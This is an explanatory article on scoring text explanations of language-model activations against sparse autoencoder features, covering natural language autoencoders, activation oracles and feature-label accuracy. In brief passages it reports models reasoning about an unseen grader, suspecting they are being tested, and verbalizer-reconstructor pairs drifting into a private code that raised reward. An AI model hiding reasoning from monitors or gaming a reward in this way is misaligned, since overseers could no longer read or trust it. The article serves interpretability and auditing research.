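# Sparse Autoencoder Features as a Check on Text Explanations of Language Model Activations

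## Activations, SAE features and text explanations

Language models compute with long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside these models, has produced two ways to make activations readable. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that breaks an activation into a handful of components, called features, from a large learned inventory. A text explanation is a few lines of ordinary English that a second language model writes about a single activation. Text explanations are easier to read than SAE features, but they are harder to trust because nobody has a correct explanation to compare them with. Some researchers therefore compare them with the SAE features active at the same point in the text, and consider an explanation better supported the more it agrees with those features.

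Auditors already use such explanations when they examine models before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers used them during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned. If an explanation is wrong in such a case, the auditor can't catch the mistake by reading the transcript.

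### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to it the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small network that processes each token separately. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token after one layer is an activation. In a large model an activation has thousands of entries, but it may not contain information present at another layer or on an earlier token.

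Looking for the kind of text that raises each entry of an activation (loosely, each neuron) is the simplest way to read the activation, but it mostly fails. Two hypotheses explain why, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) builds on both. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and the concept is present to the extent that the activation points that way. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than an activation has entries by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand exactly perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly so. Because these directions overlap, each neuron takes part in many features (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*),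 and a high value on one neuron could come from any of them.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

If activations are sums of a few directions out of very many, it is natural to learn those directions from data, as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces SAEs to decades of work on sparse coding and dates their arrival at billion-parameter models to around mid-2024. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate code. Traditional autoencoders limit the code by making it shorter than the input. An SAE's code is much longer than the input, but training pushes nearly all of it to zero.

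Take an activation $x$ and a dictionary of $F$ directions. The encoder computes one strength for each direction:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The list of $F$ strengths is the sparse code. The decoder multiplies each direction $d_i$ by its strength and adds up the results, together with a fixed offset $b$:

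$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together so as to make a loss small over a large collection of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|\right]$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second penalizes every active direction in proportion to its strength, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty includes the factor $\|d_i\|$, the length of the direction, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening all the directions, without changing the rebuilt activation.

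In a toy example with invented labels, activations have four entries, the offset is zero, and the encoder returns zero for all but three directions in the dictionary.

| Part | Strength | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Golden Gate Bridge" | 4 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (2, 2, 2, 2) |
| "travel advice" | 2 | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| "end of a clause" | 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) |
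| Error term | | | (0.1, −0.2, 0.1, 0.2) |
| **Activation** | | | **(3.7, 1.6, 3.1, 1.2)** |

The first entry of the activation, 3.7, is the sum of 2, 1 and 0.6 from the three features and 0.1 from the error term, so nobody could recover the features from that entry alone. The three features add up to (3.6, 1.8, 3, 1), and the error term is the difference between the activation and this sum. The error term's squared length is 0.10 and the feature strengths add up to 7, so this activation contributes $0.10 + 7\lambda$ to the loss. Without the weak third feature, "end of a clause", and with the other two unchanged, it would contribute $0.90 + 6\lambda$. Including the third feature therefore lowers the loss only if $\lambda$ is below 0.8. With a larger $\lambda$, its contribution would become part of the error term, and the feature would not appear in the list of active features.

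The L0 of a code is the number of features with a strength above zero, which is 3 in the toy case. Researchers usually report its average over many tokens. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. In all three, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the rebuilt activations captured at least 65 percent of the variance of the originals. Roughly 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

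*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) notes that a sparsity penalty on feature strengths also shrinks them below their proper size. Later designs control sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. BatchTopK sets the total for a whole batch of inputs, so some tokens get more features than others, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for activation. Which features count as active on a token therefore depends partly on a setting that an engineer chose.

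The loss does not reward directions that people can understand, and a trained SAE produces directions with numbers but no names. To name a feature, a person or a language model looks at the texts on which it is strongest and writes down what they have in common. Feature 31,164,353 in the 34-million dictionary is labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" because its strongest examples mention the bridge. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat such a description as a hypothesis about how the feature behaves, which further texts can support or refute. Labels vary a good deal in how well they hold up.

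### Prompting a model to describe its own activations

An SAE produces a list of labels that the reader has to piece together. Text explanation methods avoid this by giving the activation to a language model, which writes the explanation. The earliest versions needed no training.

*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) uses a chat model's ability to summarize text to explain the model's own activations. The researchers run the model on some text and store one activation. They then run it on a prompt that contains a placeholder and a request to summarize the message, and at an early layer they replace the placeholder's vector with the stored activation. The model generates a summary as if the activation were a passage. In one test, they used descriptions of synthetic game worlds, in which the state of every object is known, and asked the model to choose between two possible states of an object.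 The answers recovered 60 to 80 percent of the information, about as much as a simple classifier trained on 100 examples.

Language models tend to continue text once they have started, so an explanation can include details that the activation doesn't encode. For example, an activation that encodes only "Mount Everest" may yield the sentence "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". Chen and colleagues therefore compute a relevancy score for each word, which is its probability with the activation in place minus its probability without it, given the same preceding words. A word that is about equally likely either way scores near zero.

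In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) built a more general framework at about the same time. The second prompt can be chosen to draw out whatever information a researcher wants, the activation can be inserted at any layer, and the second model can be larger than the first. They applied the method layer by layer to the last token of "Alexander the Great". Activations from early layers produced "Great Britain", those from later layers "the Great Depression", and only those from still later layers Alexander himself, so the description depended heavily on which layer the activation came from. Moving the activation to a new prompt prevents any more information from the original text from reaching it. But they also note that the layers above the insertion point still compute and can add information that the activation never contained, a limit that applies to every later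 method of this kind.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Training helps because an ordinary language model has not previously received activations in place of words. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about activations, in 2024, and fine-tuned a language model on examples with known answers. Such answers are hard to get, so they used system prompts that determine them. A prompt might instruct an assistant to act like a pirate or keep to some constraint. The researchers then stored activations from the conversation that followed and paired them with questions the instruction answers, such as what tone the assistant takes.

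In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended this recipe and named the resulting models activation oracles. An oracle receives a prompt containing the layer number, one placeholder for each activation, and a question in plain English. After the oracle's second layer, a fixed operation rescales each activation to the length of the vector at its placeholder and adds it to that vector. The researchers kept the planted system prompts and added seven yes/no classification tasks (such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true), along with a task that needs no human labels, in which the oracle predicts the tokens that came before or after the given activations. The full dataset had about a million examples.

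The most striking tests concern information that appears nowhere in the text. In one, a model had learned to play a version of the party game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, yet it named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. This is evidence that oracles can read some information from activations. But about four in five answers were wrong, and a user who did not know the secret word would have had no easy way to tell which were right.

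Another problem is that questions contain hints. If an oracle is asked whether the model inferred that its user was a Russian speaker, it can produce a plausible answer from the question alone.

### Natural language autoencoders

Planted answers also limit training to the few kinds of fact that researchers know how to plant. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) removed the need for answers with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into text and the text back into an activation. The text replaces the sparse code of an SAE, and a description is good if the second step can rebuild the original activation from it.

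The system uses two modified copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector in four or five snippets, with the activation in place of one special token. It generates up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor stops at the layer the activation came from. It receives the description but not the activation or the original text, and a learned linear map plus offset turns the reconstructor's last activation into an estimate of the original activation.

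Because the researchers scale all activations to length 1, the squared distance between original and guess depends only on the angle between them. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) spells out the resulting reward for a description $v$ of an activation $z$:

$$r = -2\,(1 - \cos(z, \hat{z}))$$

A perfect reconstruction earns 0, a guess at right angles to the original earns −2, and one that points the opposite way earns −4. For reporting, researchers convert the average error into the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

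$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean activation}}$$

For example, if guessing the mean gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA gave an error of 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. An FVE of 0 means the text gave no improvement over guessing the mean, and 1 means the reconstruction is exact.

Training has two stages. Without it, the verbalizer is a plain copy of the model that has never received an activation in place of a word, so it outputs nonsense. The first stage, called the warm start, is supervised training on examples written by another model. The researchers cut off texts at random points and store the activation of the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then reads each truncated text and lists the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. *How robust are natural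 language autoencoders* gives the number of texts as about 500,000. One of them, on Korean history, ends partway through a name, at "Annals of the Jos", and Claude's list begins with the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. The verbalizer learns to produce the list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. This stage alone yields an FVE of around 0.3 to 0.4.

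The verbalizer learns from Claude's guesses about what a model might attend to, which Claude makes from the text without seeing the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

In the second stage, the verbalizer and reconstructor train on fresh activations without any written examples. The verbalizer samples several descriptions of each activation, the reconstructor estimates the activation from each description, and reinforcement learning makes descriptions that lead to a small error more likely. The reconstructor trains by ordinary regression on the verbalizer's current descriptions. For the three Claude models in the study, the FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. It grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain takes more steps than the one before. On Gemma-3-27B, an open model,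 training for a day and a half on sixteen high-end chips raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

The reward does not measure whether an explanation is true or even written in English. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising, because the two parts used a code of their own. To limit this drift, the researchers subtract a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty from the reward, which grows as the verbalizer's next-token probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. The readable style of NLA explanations therefore comes more from the warm start and the penalty than from training for good reconstruction.

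### One token or many texts

Text explanations and feature labels can look alike, since both are short pieces of English usually written by a language model. A text explanation describes the activation on one token of one text, and the next token gets a new explanation. A feature label, which describes one direction in the dictionary, is written once from examples across many texts and stays the same wherever the feature fires.

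Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and applied the NLA to the activation at the line break that follows. The explanation included snippets about playful verse, a joke with an animal in it, and a line that would probably end in "rabbit". An SAE applied to the same activation would return a list of features with their strengths, and each feature's label would have come from other texts. A label such as "rabbits" contains no information about this poem or an upcoming rhyme, so the reader has to infer any link between the feature and the plan.

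This also affects how far each can be tested. Anyone can check a feature label by running the SAE on new text and seeing whether the feature fires where the label implies it should. A text explanation can't be checked this way, because it describes an activation that occurs once and makes no prediction about other texts. The distinction is slightly less clear for activation oracles, which accept either an activation or an SAE direction as input and produce a feature label when given an SAE direction. Newer NLAs also depart somewhat from explaining a single activation. Bazzani and Mossing give their verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once, although the reconstructor still has to rebuild only one of them.

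### The missing answer key

Some claims in a text explanation are easy to check against the prompt. For example, one snippet from the couplet quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the prompt. The claim that the model was heading for "rabbit" can't be checked this way because it is about the model's internal state. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, explains that the method trains on reconstruction because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check an explanation against it directly. A good reconstruction is a weak substitute for a direct check because, as Šekrst and Geld object, a text can contain enough information to identify the right activation and still misdescribe what that activation does.

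The remaining option is to get a second reading of the same vector by other means. SAE features are an obvious candidate. They are available for the same layer and token, an SAE needs no list of questions in advance, and its training never involves the explanation under test. The encoder is also much simpler than a verbalizer, since it only multiplies, adds and sets negative values to zero. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presume that this gives it less capacity to invent content than a full language model, which could infer a plausible story from a few cues. They therefore included agreement with SAE features among their measures of NLA quality. However, SAE features also come from a trained network, their labels are guessed from examples, and researchers dispute how closely the features correspond to anything the model uses.

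## Scoring an explanation against the active features

To compare a text explanation with SAE features, a researcher breaks the explanation into a list of claims and lists the labels of the active SAE features. A judge, usually a language model, decides which claims and labels match, and the share of matches is the score. Each step involves a choice that affects the result, so a score is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports those choices.

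### From an activation to a score

The procedure gives a single activation to both the explainer and the SAE, so the SAE must be trained on the model and layer that the activation comes from.

A typical activation has too many active features for a useful comparison. The SAEs in a preliminary experiment by Karvonen and colleagues had 65,000 features each, with about 80 active on an average token. Among 80 labels, a judge can probably find a partial match for almost any claim, so the researcher keeps only the features that contribute most to the rebuilt activation, say the top ten. The size of a feature's contribution is its strength times the length of its direction. Strength alone is a poor basis for ranking because it depends on how the SAE scales its directions.

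A short list of active features can leave out most of the activation. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an SAE on GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters, and picked out fifteen features that responded to particular names. These fifteen explained 31 percent of the variance of the activations, whereas the whole SAE explained 99.7 percent. Munigety chose the features for their selectivity, and the fifteen strongest might have explained more. Still, a correct claim about the part of the activation that a list omits matches nothing on the list.

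The researcher then looks up a label for each feature. The public website Neuronpedia provides labels for some open models. The judge works with the labels, not the features themselves, so any error in a label carries over into the score.

The explanation also has to be split into separate claims, because a single sentence can contain several. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the claims in each explanation into those about the text so far, those about how the text will continue, and those that can't be checked. They graded only the claims about the text so far, since those can be checked against the text. A comparison with SAE features can also cover claims about what the model predicts or represents internally, for which an auditor most needs a second reading.

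Repetition complicates the scoring. The NLA explanation of the carrot couplet mentioned a rabbit in every snippet. If each mention counts as a separate claim, a single guess can make up most of the score. In a judge prompt for a different test, Bazzani and Mossing tell the model to count as one claim any repetitions of the same meaning, or any details that refine a single description. The same rule would suit an SAE comparison.

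Next, the judge receives a claim and the list of labels and decides whether any label supports it. If the prompt also includes the original text, the judge may accept a claim because the text supports it, even when no label does. The score would then partly measure agreement with the text, which a researcher can check without an SAE.

The judge also needs a rule for partial matches. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) contains a rubric for a closely related task, in which GPT-4.1-mini compares a new description of an SAE feature with the feature's existing label. The judge rates the match from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (the same or highly similar), and the researchers convert the rating to a score between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.25. In one example from the prompt, the description "mentions of jazz musicians and concerts" gets a 4, or 0.75 after conversion, for the label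 "references to music". A yes/no judge would have to give that description full credit or none. The researchers also instruct the judge to choose 5 when it is unsure between 4 and 5.

Finally, the researcher averages over many activations. Suppose the active features support 1 of 2 claims in one explanation and all 8 claims in another. The average of the two shares is 0.75, but pooling all ten claims gives 0.9 because the longer explanation counts for more.

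### Support and coverage

A researcher can count matches starting from either the claims or the features. The research group EleutherAI made a similar distinction when scoring feature labels. It treats a label as a classifier that predicts whether the feature is present in a text. A good label has high recall, so it picks out most of the texts on which the feature fires, and high precision, so the feature fires on most of the texts the label picks out.

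For a text explanation and a list of the $k$ strongest features, the counterpart of precision is SAE support:

$$\text{support} = \frac{\text{number of claims that match at least one label}}{\text{number of claims}}$$

The counterpart of recall is coverage:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of features that the explanation mentions}}{k}$$

In an invented example, a news item begins "The island ferry stayed in port on Tuesday because of high", and an explainer describes the activation at the word "high". Its text contains six claims. The researcher keeps the ten strongest features, and the judge finds these matches:

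| Claim | Matching labels |
|---|---|
| The text is a news report | "news reporting" |
| It is about a ferry | "ships and boats", "public transport" |
| A service is not running | "cancellations and delays" |
| The next word will name bad weather | "storms and wind" |
| The ferry holds 400 passengers | none |
| A stranded passenger complains | none |

Four of the six claims match a label, so support is 0.67. The explanation mentions five of the ten features, so coverage is 0.50. Four claims can cover five features because one claim can match two features. The explanation leaves out the features labeled "islands", "days of the week", "reasons and causes", "adjective before a noun" and "past-tense verbs".

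Either score is easy to raise at the expense of the other. An explanation consisting only of "The text is a news report" would have a support of 1 and a coverage of 0.1. One that listed every possible topic would have full coverage and very little support.

Both scores also depend on $k$. With a consistent judge, a longer list can raise support but cannot lower it. Suppose the researcher kept twenty features, and one of the ten new labels, "crowds", matched the claim about the stranded passenger. Support would rise to 0.83 and coverage would fall to 0.30, although the explanation and the activation had not changed.

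The two scores show an auditor different problems. Low support means the explanation makes claims that the features don't back up, some of which may be invented. Low coverage means the explanation leaves out things the SAE detected. Some omissions, such as past-tense verbs, are harmless for most audits, but leaving out a strong feature for deception would be a serious failure and would not affect the support score.

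### The comparison in Anthropic's NLA paper

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their comparison with SAE features as one of several behavioural tests for problems that could develop while reconstruction improves. The others test for hidden codes between the verbalizer and the reconstructor, declining writing quality, and false claims about the text.

The paper evaluates NLAs for three models: Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each NLA reads a layer two-thirds of the way through its model. The NLAs had the same training data but different training budgets, so the researchers caution against comparing them as if they differed only in model size. The examples in the SAE evaluation come from several checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training) of the Opus 4.6 NLA. It is unclear from the text whether the two Haiku NLAs were also tested this way.

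Much of the procedure is also missing from the paper's readable text. The paper describes the evaluation in an interactive graphic, and the text does not include the wording of the rubric, the score scale, the number of features the researchers kept, or what material the judge received.

The researchers report that SAE features and explanations generally show "strong agreement", but they give no number for it, and the readable text doesn't include the values on the curve over training. They describe a trend for two of the other measures, with writing quality declining steadily and the rate of false claims staying roughly flat, but they describe only the overall level of SAE support.

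The trend would be informative because the verbalizer is first trained to imitate Claude's guesses about which features a model would use. If support were already high at the end of this warm start, the agreement might come from plausible guessing. A rise during reinforcement learning would be better evidence that the verbalizer had learned to extract more from the activation, although it could also come from a shift towards safer claims.

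Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examine whether explanations "are supported by SAE features", which concerns support and not coverage. They report nothing about features that the explanations omit. Their result therefore gives an auditor some reason to believe the claims in an NLA explanation, but no reason to assume that the explanation is complete.

They add that agreement is hard to measure precisely, because an explanation's claims are often more specific than the broad concepts that SAE features tend to capture. For example, the claim that the second line of the carrot couplet would end in "rabbit" is much more specific than a label such as "rabbits". A strict judge would reject the claim, penalizing the explanation for including more detail than a label can express, while a lenient judge would give credit for a detail that no feature confirms.

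The researchers found strong agreement despite this mismatch, so their judge probably accepted broad features as support for narrower claims. That would fit the caption to their results, which describes the explanations as well supported overall even though many of their specific claims are inaccurate. For example, an explanation may name the wrong king of the Joseon dynasty and still match a label about Korean history. If the judge accepted such matches, the score mostly measures whether the explanation has the right topic.

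It is also unclear how well the SAE judge performed, because the paper's main text doesn't report checking it against human grades. The researchers did check a different grader this way, one that looked for signs that a model suspected it was being tested. Two of them graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with that grader 97 percent of the time.

Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, an open model, and reused or adapted several of the earlier evaluations, but they did not measure SAE support. Instead, they graded claims against the source text, using one explanation from each of 1,000 documents. The finding of strong agreement therefore rests on the original evaluation.

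### Features from the wrong token

Even a precise score would be hard to interpret without a baseline. Any explanation that gets the topic right will match some labels, because the topic affects the features on many tokens of the same document. To estimate how much of the score comes from this, a researcher can keep the explanation and replace the features with those of a different token $t'$ from the same document. The difference is the part of the support that is specific to the activation at the original token $t$:

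$$\text{specific support} = \text{support}(e, F_t) - \text{support}(e, F_{t'})$$

Here $e$ is the explanation and $F_t$ is the list of strongest features on token $t$.

In the invented ferry example, suppose the word "refund" appears a few sentences later. The ten strongest features on "refund" include "news reporting", "ships and boats" and "cancellations and delays", but none about the weather. Three of the explanation's six claims still match, so its support on this wrong token is 0.50, compared with the original 0.67. Only the difference of 0.17 is specific to the original activation, and it comes from one claim, the prediction that the next word will name bad weather.

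This control also removes some of the effect of a lenient judge. Suppose the judge accepted "ships and boats" as support for the claim that the ferry holds 400 passengers. Support would rise to 0.83 on the right token and 0.67 on the wrong one, but the difference would still be 0.17. The control also helps with vague explanations. When Bazzani and Mossing penalized false claims throughout training, their NLA's explanations became vaguer. For a text about a Korean-language event, the original NLA had named particular universities, while the penalized version described an academic event or presentation in a "likely university setting". That description would probably match some feature on almost every token, so its support could be high while its specific support stayed near zero. A judge could also rate vagueness directly, but *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that this takes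 careful prompt design and manual spot checks.

However, some of what the subtraction removes is correct. The activations at "high" and "refund" may well both encode that the text is a news report. Specific support therefore measures how much an explanation adds beyond what the two tokens have in common, and a low value doesn't mean that the shared claims are wrong. It is best to report specific support next to the ordinary score.

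The choice of the wrong token also matters, because a token from an unrelated document makes the test too easy. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment that did not use SAE features. The reconstructor of a released NLA judged pairs of candidate explanations, and the one that gave the better reconstruction won. An activation's own explanation beat explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat a rewritten version with a single false claim only 60.2 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is about one and a half standard errors above chance. A method can therefore get a perfect score against unrelated texts even if it barely distinguishes a true detail from a false one.

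*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) uses a similar baseline in a study of models fine-tuned to have a known quirk. An activation oracle describes how the activations changed, an investigator model guesses the quirk from the descriptions, and a judge scores the guess using criteria for that family of quirks. To measure how often a judge gives credit by accident, the researchers also applied each judge to models with quirks from other families. They left out the pairing of the cake-baking and Italian-food families because the two shared some prompts. An SAE comparison needs similar care, since neighbouring tokens can share so much content that their features provide little contrast.

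The LessWrong post *explaining sae features with foreign natural language* applies the idea to single features. It takes 45 feature directions from an SAE for Qwen2.5-7B and has the model's NLA describe each one. It then translates the directions into the activation space of Gemma-3-27B with a linear map and has that model's NLA describe them too. Because all NLA explanations share a format, any two of them score as somewhat similar on an automatic similarity measure. The post therefore takes the similarity between the two descriptions of the same feature and subtracts the average similarity to the descriptions of all other features. The difference is 0.163, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.118 to 0.207. It rises to 0.209 when each direction is mixed with an average activation before being passed to the Gemma NLA.

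This shows that the descriptions carried information about the particular feature, but not that they were right in detail. A feature labeled "food and recipes" became one about preparing mushrooms after the translation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the same problem of specificity. A judge that treats "mushrooms" as a match for "food" would miss the shift, as would a control that used features about war or music.

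No published comparison of text explanations with the SAE features active on the same token appears to report a mismatched control. The readable text of the NLA paper mentions none for SAE support, but the paper does estimate a noise floor for another measure, the number of transcripts whose explanations suggested that the model suspected a test. The estimate comes from running the same count on ordinary coding sessions, where 2 of 50 were positive.

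The materials for such a control are available. The LessWrong post used a released NLA for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, a public SAE for the same layer, and labels from Neuronpedia. The existing explanations can be reused, so the control adds only a second feature list for each document and another round of judging. It needs many documents because a single match changes the score of a six-claim explanation by 0.17. If specific support had a standard deviation of 0.3 across explanations, 100 documents with one explanation each would give a standard error of 0.03, small enough to distinguish a true average of 0.17 from zero.

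## How accurate the feature labels are

Labels can distort an SAE comparison in two ways. A feature may be active on a text that its label doesn't describe, which can lead the judge to find no match for a true claim or a match for a false one. A label may also be missing from the judge's list even though it fits the text, because its feature is inactive.

### Writing a label from examples

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe an open pipeline for labeling features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, and they supplied Neuronpedia with labels for several SAEs. They ran each SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where its features fired. For each feature, they gave the open model Llama 3.1 70B 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and had it write a short description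 of the pattern. They estimate the cost at about $200 per million features. Because each excerpt is only a sentence or two long, they expect poor labels for features that depend on more text.

A feature's label depends heavily on which excerpts the labeling model is given. One feature fires most strongly on the word "buffer". Given only the strongest excerpts, the model described things that separate or protect, and this label was 74 percent accurate in a test of whether it picks out texts where the feature fires. Excerpts from the whole range of strengths also included "buff" and "Buffy", and the resulting label was 93 percent accurate. For a feature about food, the strongest excerpts worked better. They produced a clear label with 89 percent accuracy, while the wider sample produced a vague remark about words near prepositions and articles, with 54 percent accuracy. Sampling the whole range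 gave better labels on average, but not for every feature.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Simulation is the oldest of the common tests. Bills and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for single neurons. A language model receives the label and a text, and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted strengths $s_t$ and the true strengths $a_t$:

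$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \; \sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are the averages over all tokens. Suppose a feature labeled "ships and boats" has true strengths of 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 and 4 on the words "The island ferry stayed in port", and the model predicts 0, 2, 8, 0, 0 and 2. The correlation is $48/\sqrt{56 \times 48}$, or about 0.93. Halving every prediction would not change the correlation, because it does not depend on the predictions' scale.

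Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on a few texts per feature and favour those that activate the feature most strongly. These samples give little evidence about texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature, so a label that is too broad can get a high score. A label that is too narrow can also score well if it fits the texts with the strongest activations.

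Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that take less compute. In detection, a model receives the label and several excerpts and decides which excerpts activate the feature. Half of them do, drawn equally from each tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths, so a label that fits only the strongest activations loses points. Detection doesn't check whether the label identifies the right token, so a label for the general topic can score well even if the feature fires only on, for example, the commas in texts about that topic.

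Fuzzing checks whether a label identifies the right tokens. Some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model decides whether the feature fires on them. This test can miss errors about context. One label, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, which is below chance. It described the right kind of word, but such verbs occur in almost every text, so it was useless for identifying the texts where the feature fires. Fuzzing can also be too easy. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 because most of the wrong options were not web addresses. The same label scored 0.19 in simulation, where the model had to predict which part of the address activated the feature.

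Neither test penalizes broad labels much if the non-activating excerpts are random. For example, if a feature fires only on reports of cancelled ferries, the label "transport" would still separate the two groups almost perfectly, because few random excerpts are about transport. A judge would then accept the feature as support for a claim about trains. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, address this by choosing non-activating sentences that closely resemble the activating ones. They report that such sentences are better at exposing false labels, and that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to overlook features with several unrelated meanings.

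In one of Paulo and colleagues' tests, which used random non-activating excerpts, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Labels assigned to features at random scored 0.51 on both. The typical label is therefore informative, but its scores are only about halfway between guessing and perfect prediction. A quarter of the labels scored 0.63 or less on detection.

These scores agree only moderately with human judgment. Raters graded how well the labels for 81 features described what was happening in particular texts. The rank correlation with their grades was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Researchers can use the scores, preferably fuzzing and detection together, as a rough filter to drop badly labeled features from an SAE comparison.

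### Labels that fit only strong activations

According to *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits fewer than 10 percent of that feature's activations in Claude 3 Sonnet, and a typical text that activates the feature is unrelated to the bridge. The 10 percent figure is a rough estimate by eye from a graph that Templeton and colleagues published. In a comment below the post, a colleague of its author replies that weak activations also matter less, since removing them harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones.

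A feature's label is less accurate when the feature is weak compared with its own maximum. Keeping only the ten features that contribute most to an activation excludes many weak features, but it can still include some, because the ranking compares features with each other on one token. A feature that can reach a strength of 50 may be among the top ten on some token with a strength of 5. If that feature is labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" and the explainer has invented a reference to San Francisco, the judge will probably count the invention as supported.

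The post suggests hiding every feature whose activation is below about half its maximum. An SAE comparison could easily do this, because Neuronpedia stores a maximum for each feature. It would also shorten the list of features, perhaps to nothing on some tokens, and nobody seems to have counted how often the list would be empty.

EleutherAI measured how well labels fit features at ordinary activation strengths when it tried to replace an SAE's encoder with a language model. The model had to work out which features were active from only the text and the labels. If the labels captured everything about the features, the strengths it supplied would rebuild the activation about as well as the encoder's.

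The SAE had 131,000 features, of which about 50 were active on a typical token of Gemma 2 9B. For the last token of each 32-token text, Llama 3.1 8B received the labels of all the active features, mixed with those of 1,000 inactive ones, and judged whether each feature was active. It identified 42 percent of the active features when the labels were based on texts from the whole range of activation strengths, and 34 percent when they were based only on the texts with the strongest activations. A model almost nine times the size identified 44 percent. Adding each label's fuzzing score to the 8B model's prompt raised its result to 58 percent, which suggests that knowing which labels to trust helps.

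The model also rejected about 90 percent of the inactive features. A replacement encoder would need to reject far more, because 10 percent of a dictionary this large is about 13,000 false detections for every 50 active features. An SAE comparison avoids this problem because the real encoder supplies the list of active features. A more worrying result for the comparison is that a language model recognizes the connection between an active feature's label and the text only 42 percent of the time. EleutherAI found that the model identified most of the highly active features, so a top-ten list should lose less than this average suggests.

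Labels are even less informative about how strongly a feature is active. When the model predicted the strengths of features known to be active, on a scale from 0 to 9, its predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true strengths. A researcher who wants the judge to give more weight to strong features has to include the strengths in the prompt, because the judge can't infer them from the labels.

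### Texts that fit while the feature stays silent

A true claim can also lack support because the feature that should confirm it did not fire. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how often features fire on text that fits their labels. For each label, a language model wrote ten sentences that should activate the feature strongly. The researchers then ran the sentences through the model under study and counted how many activated the feature above half of its maximum recorded on Neuronpedia.

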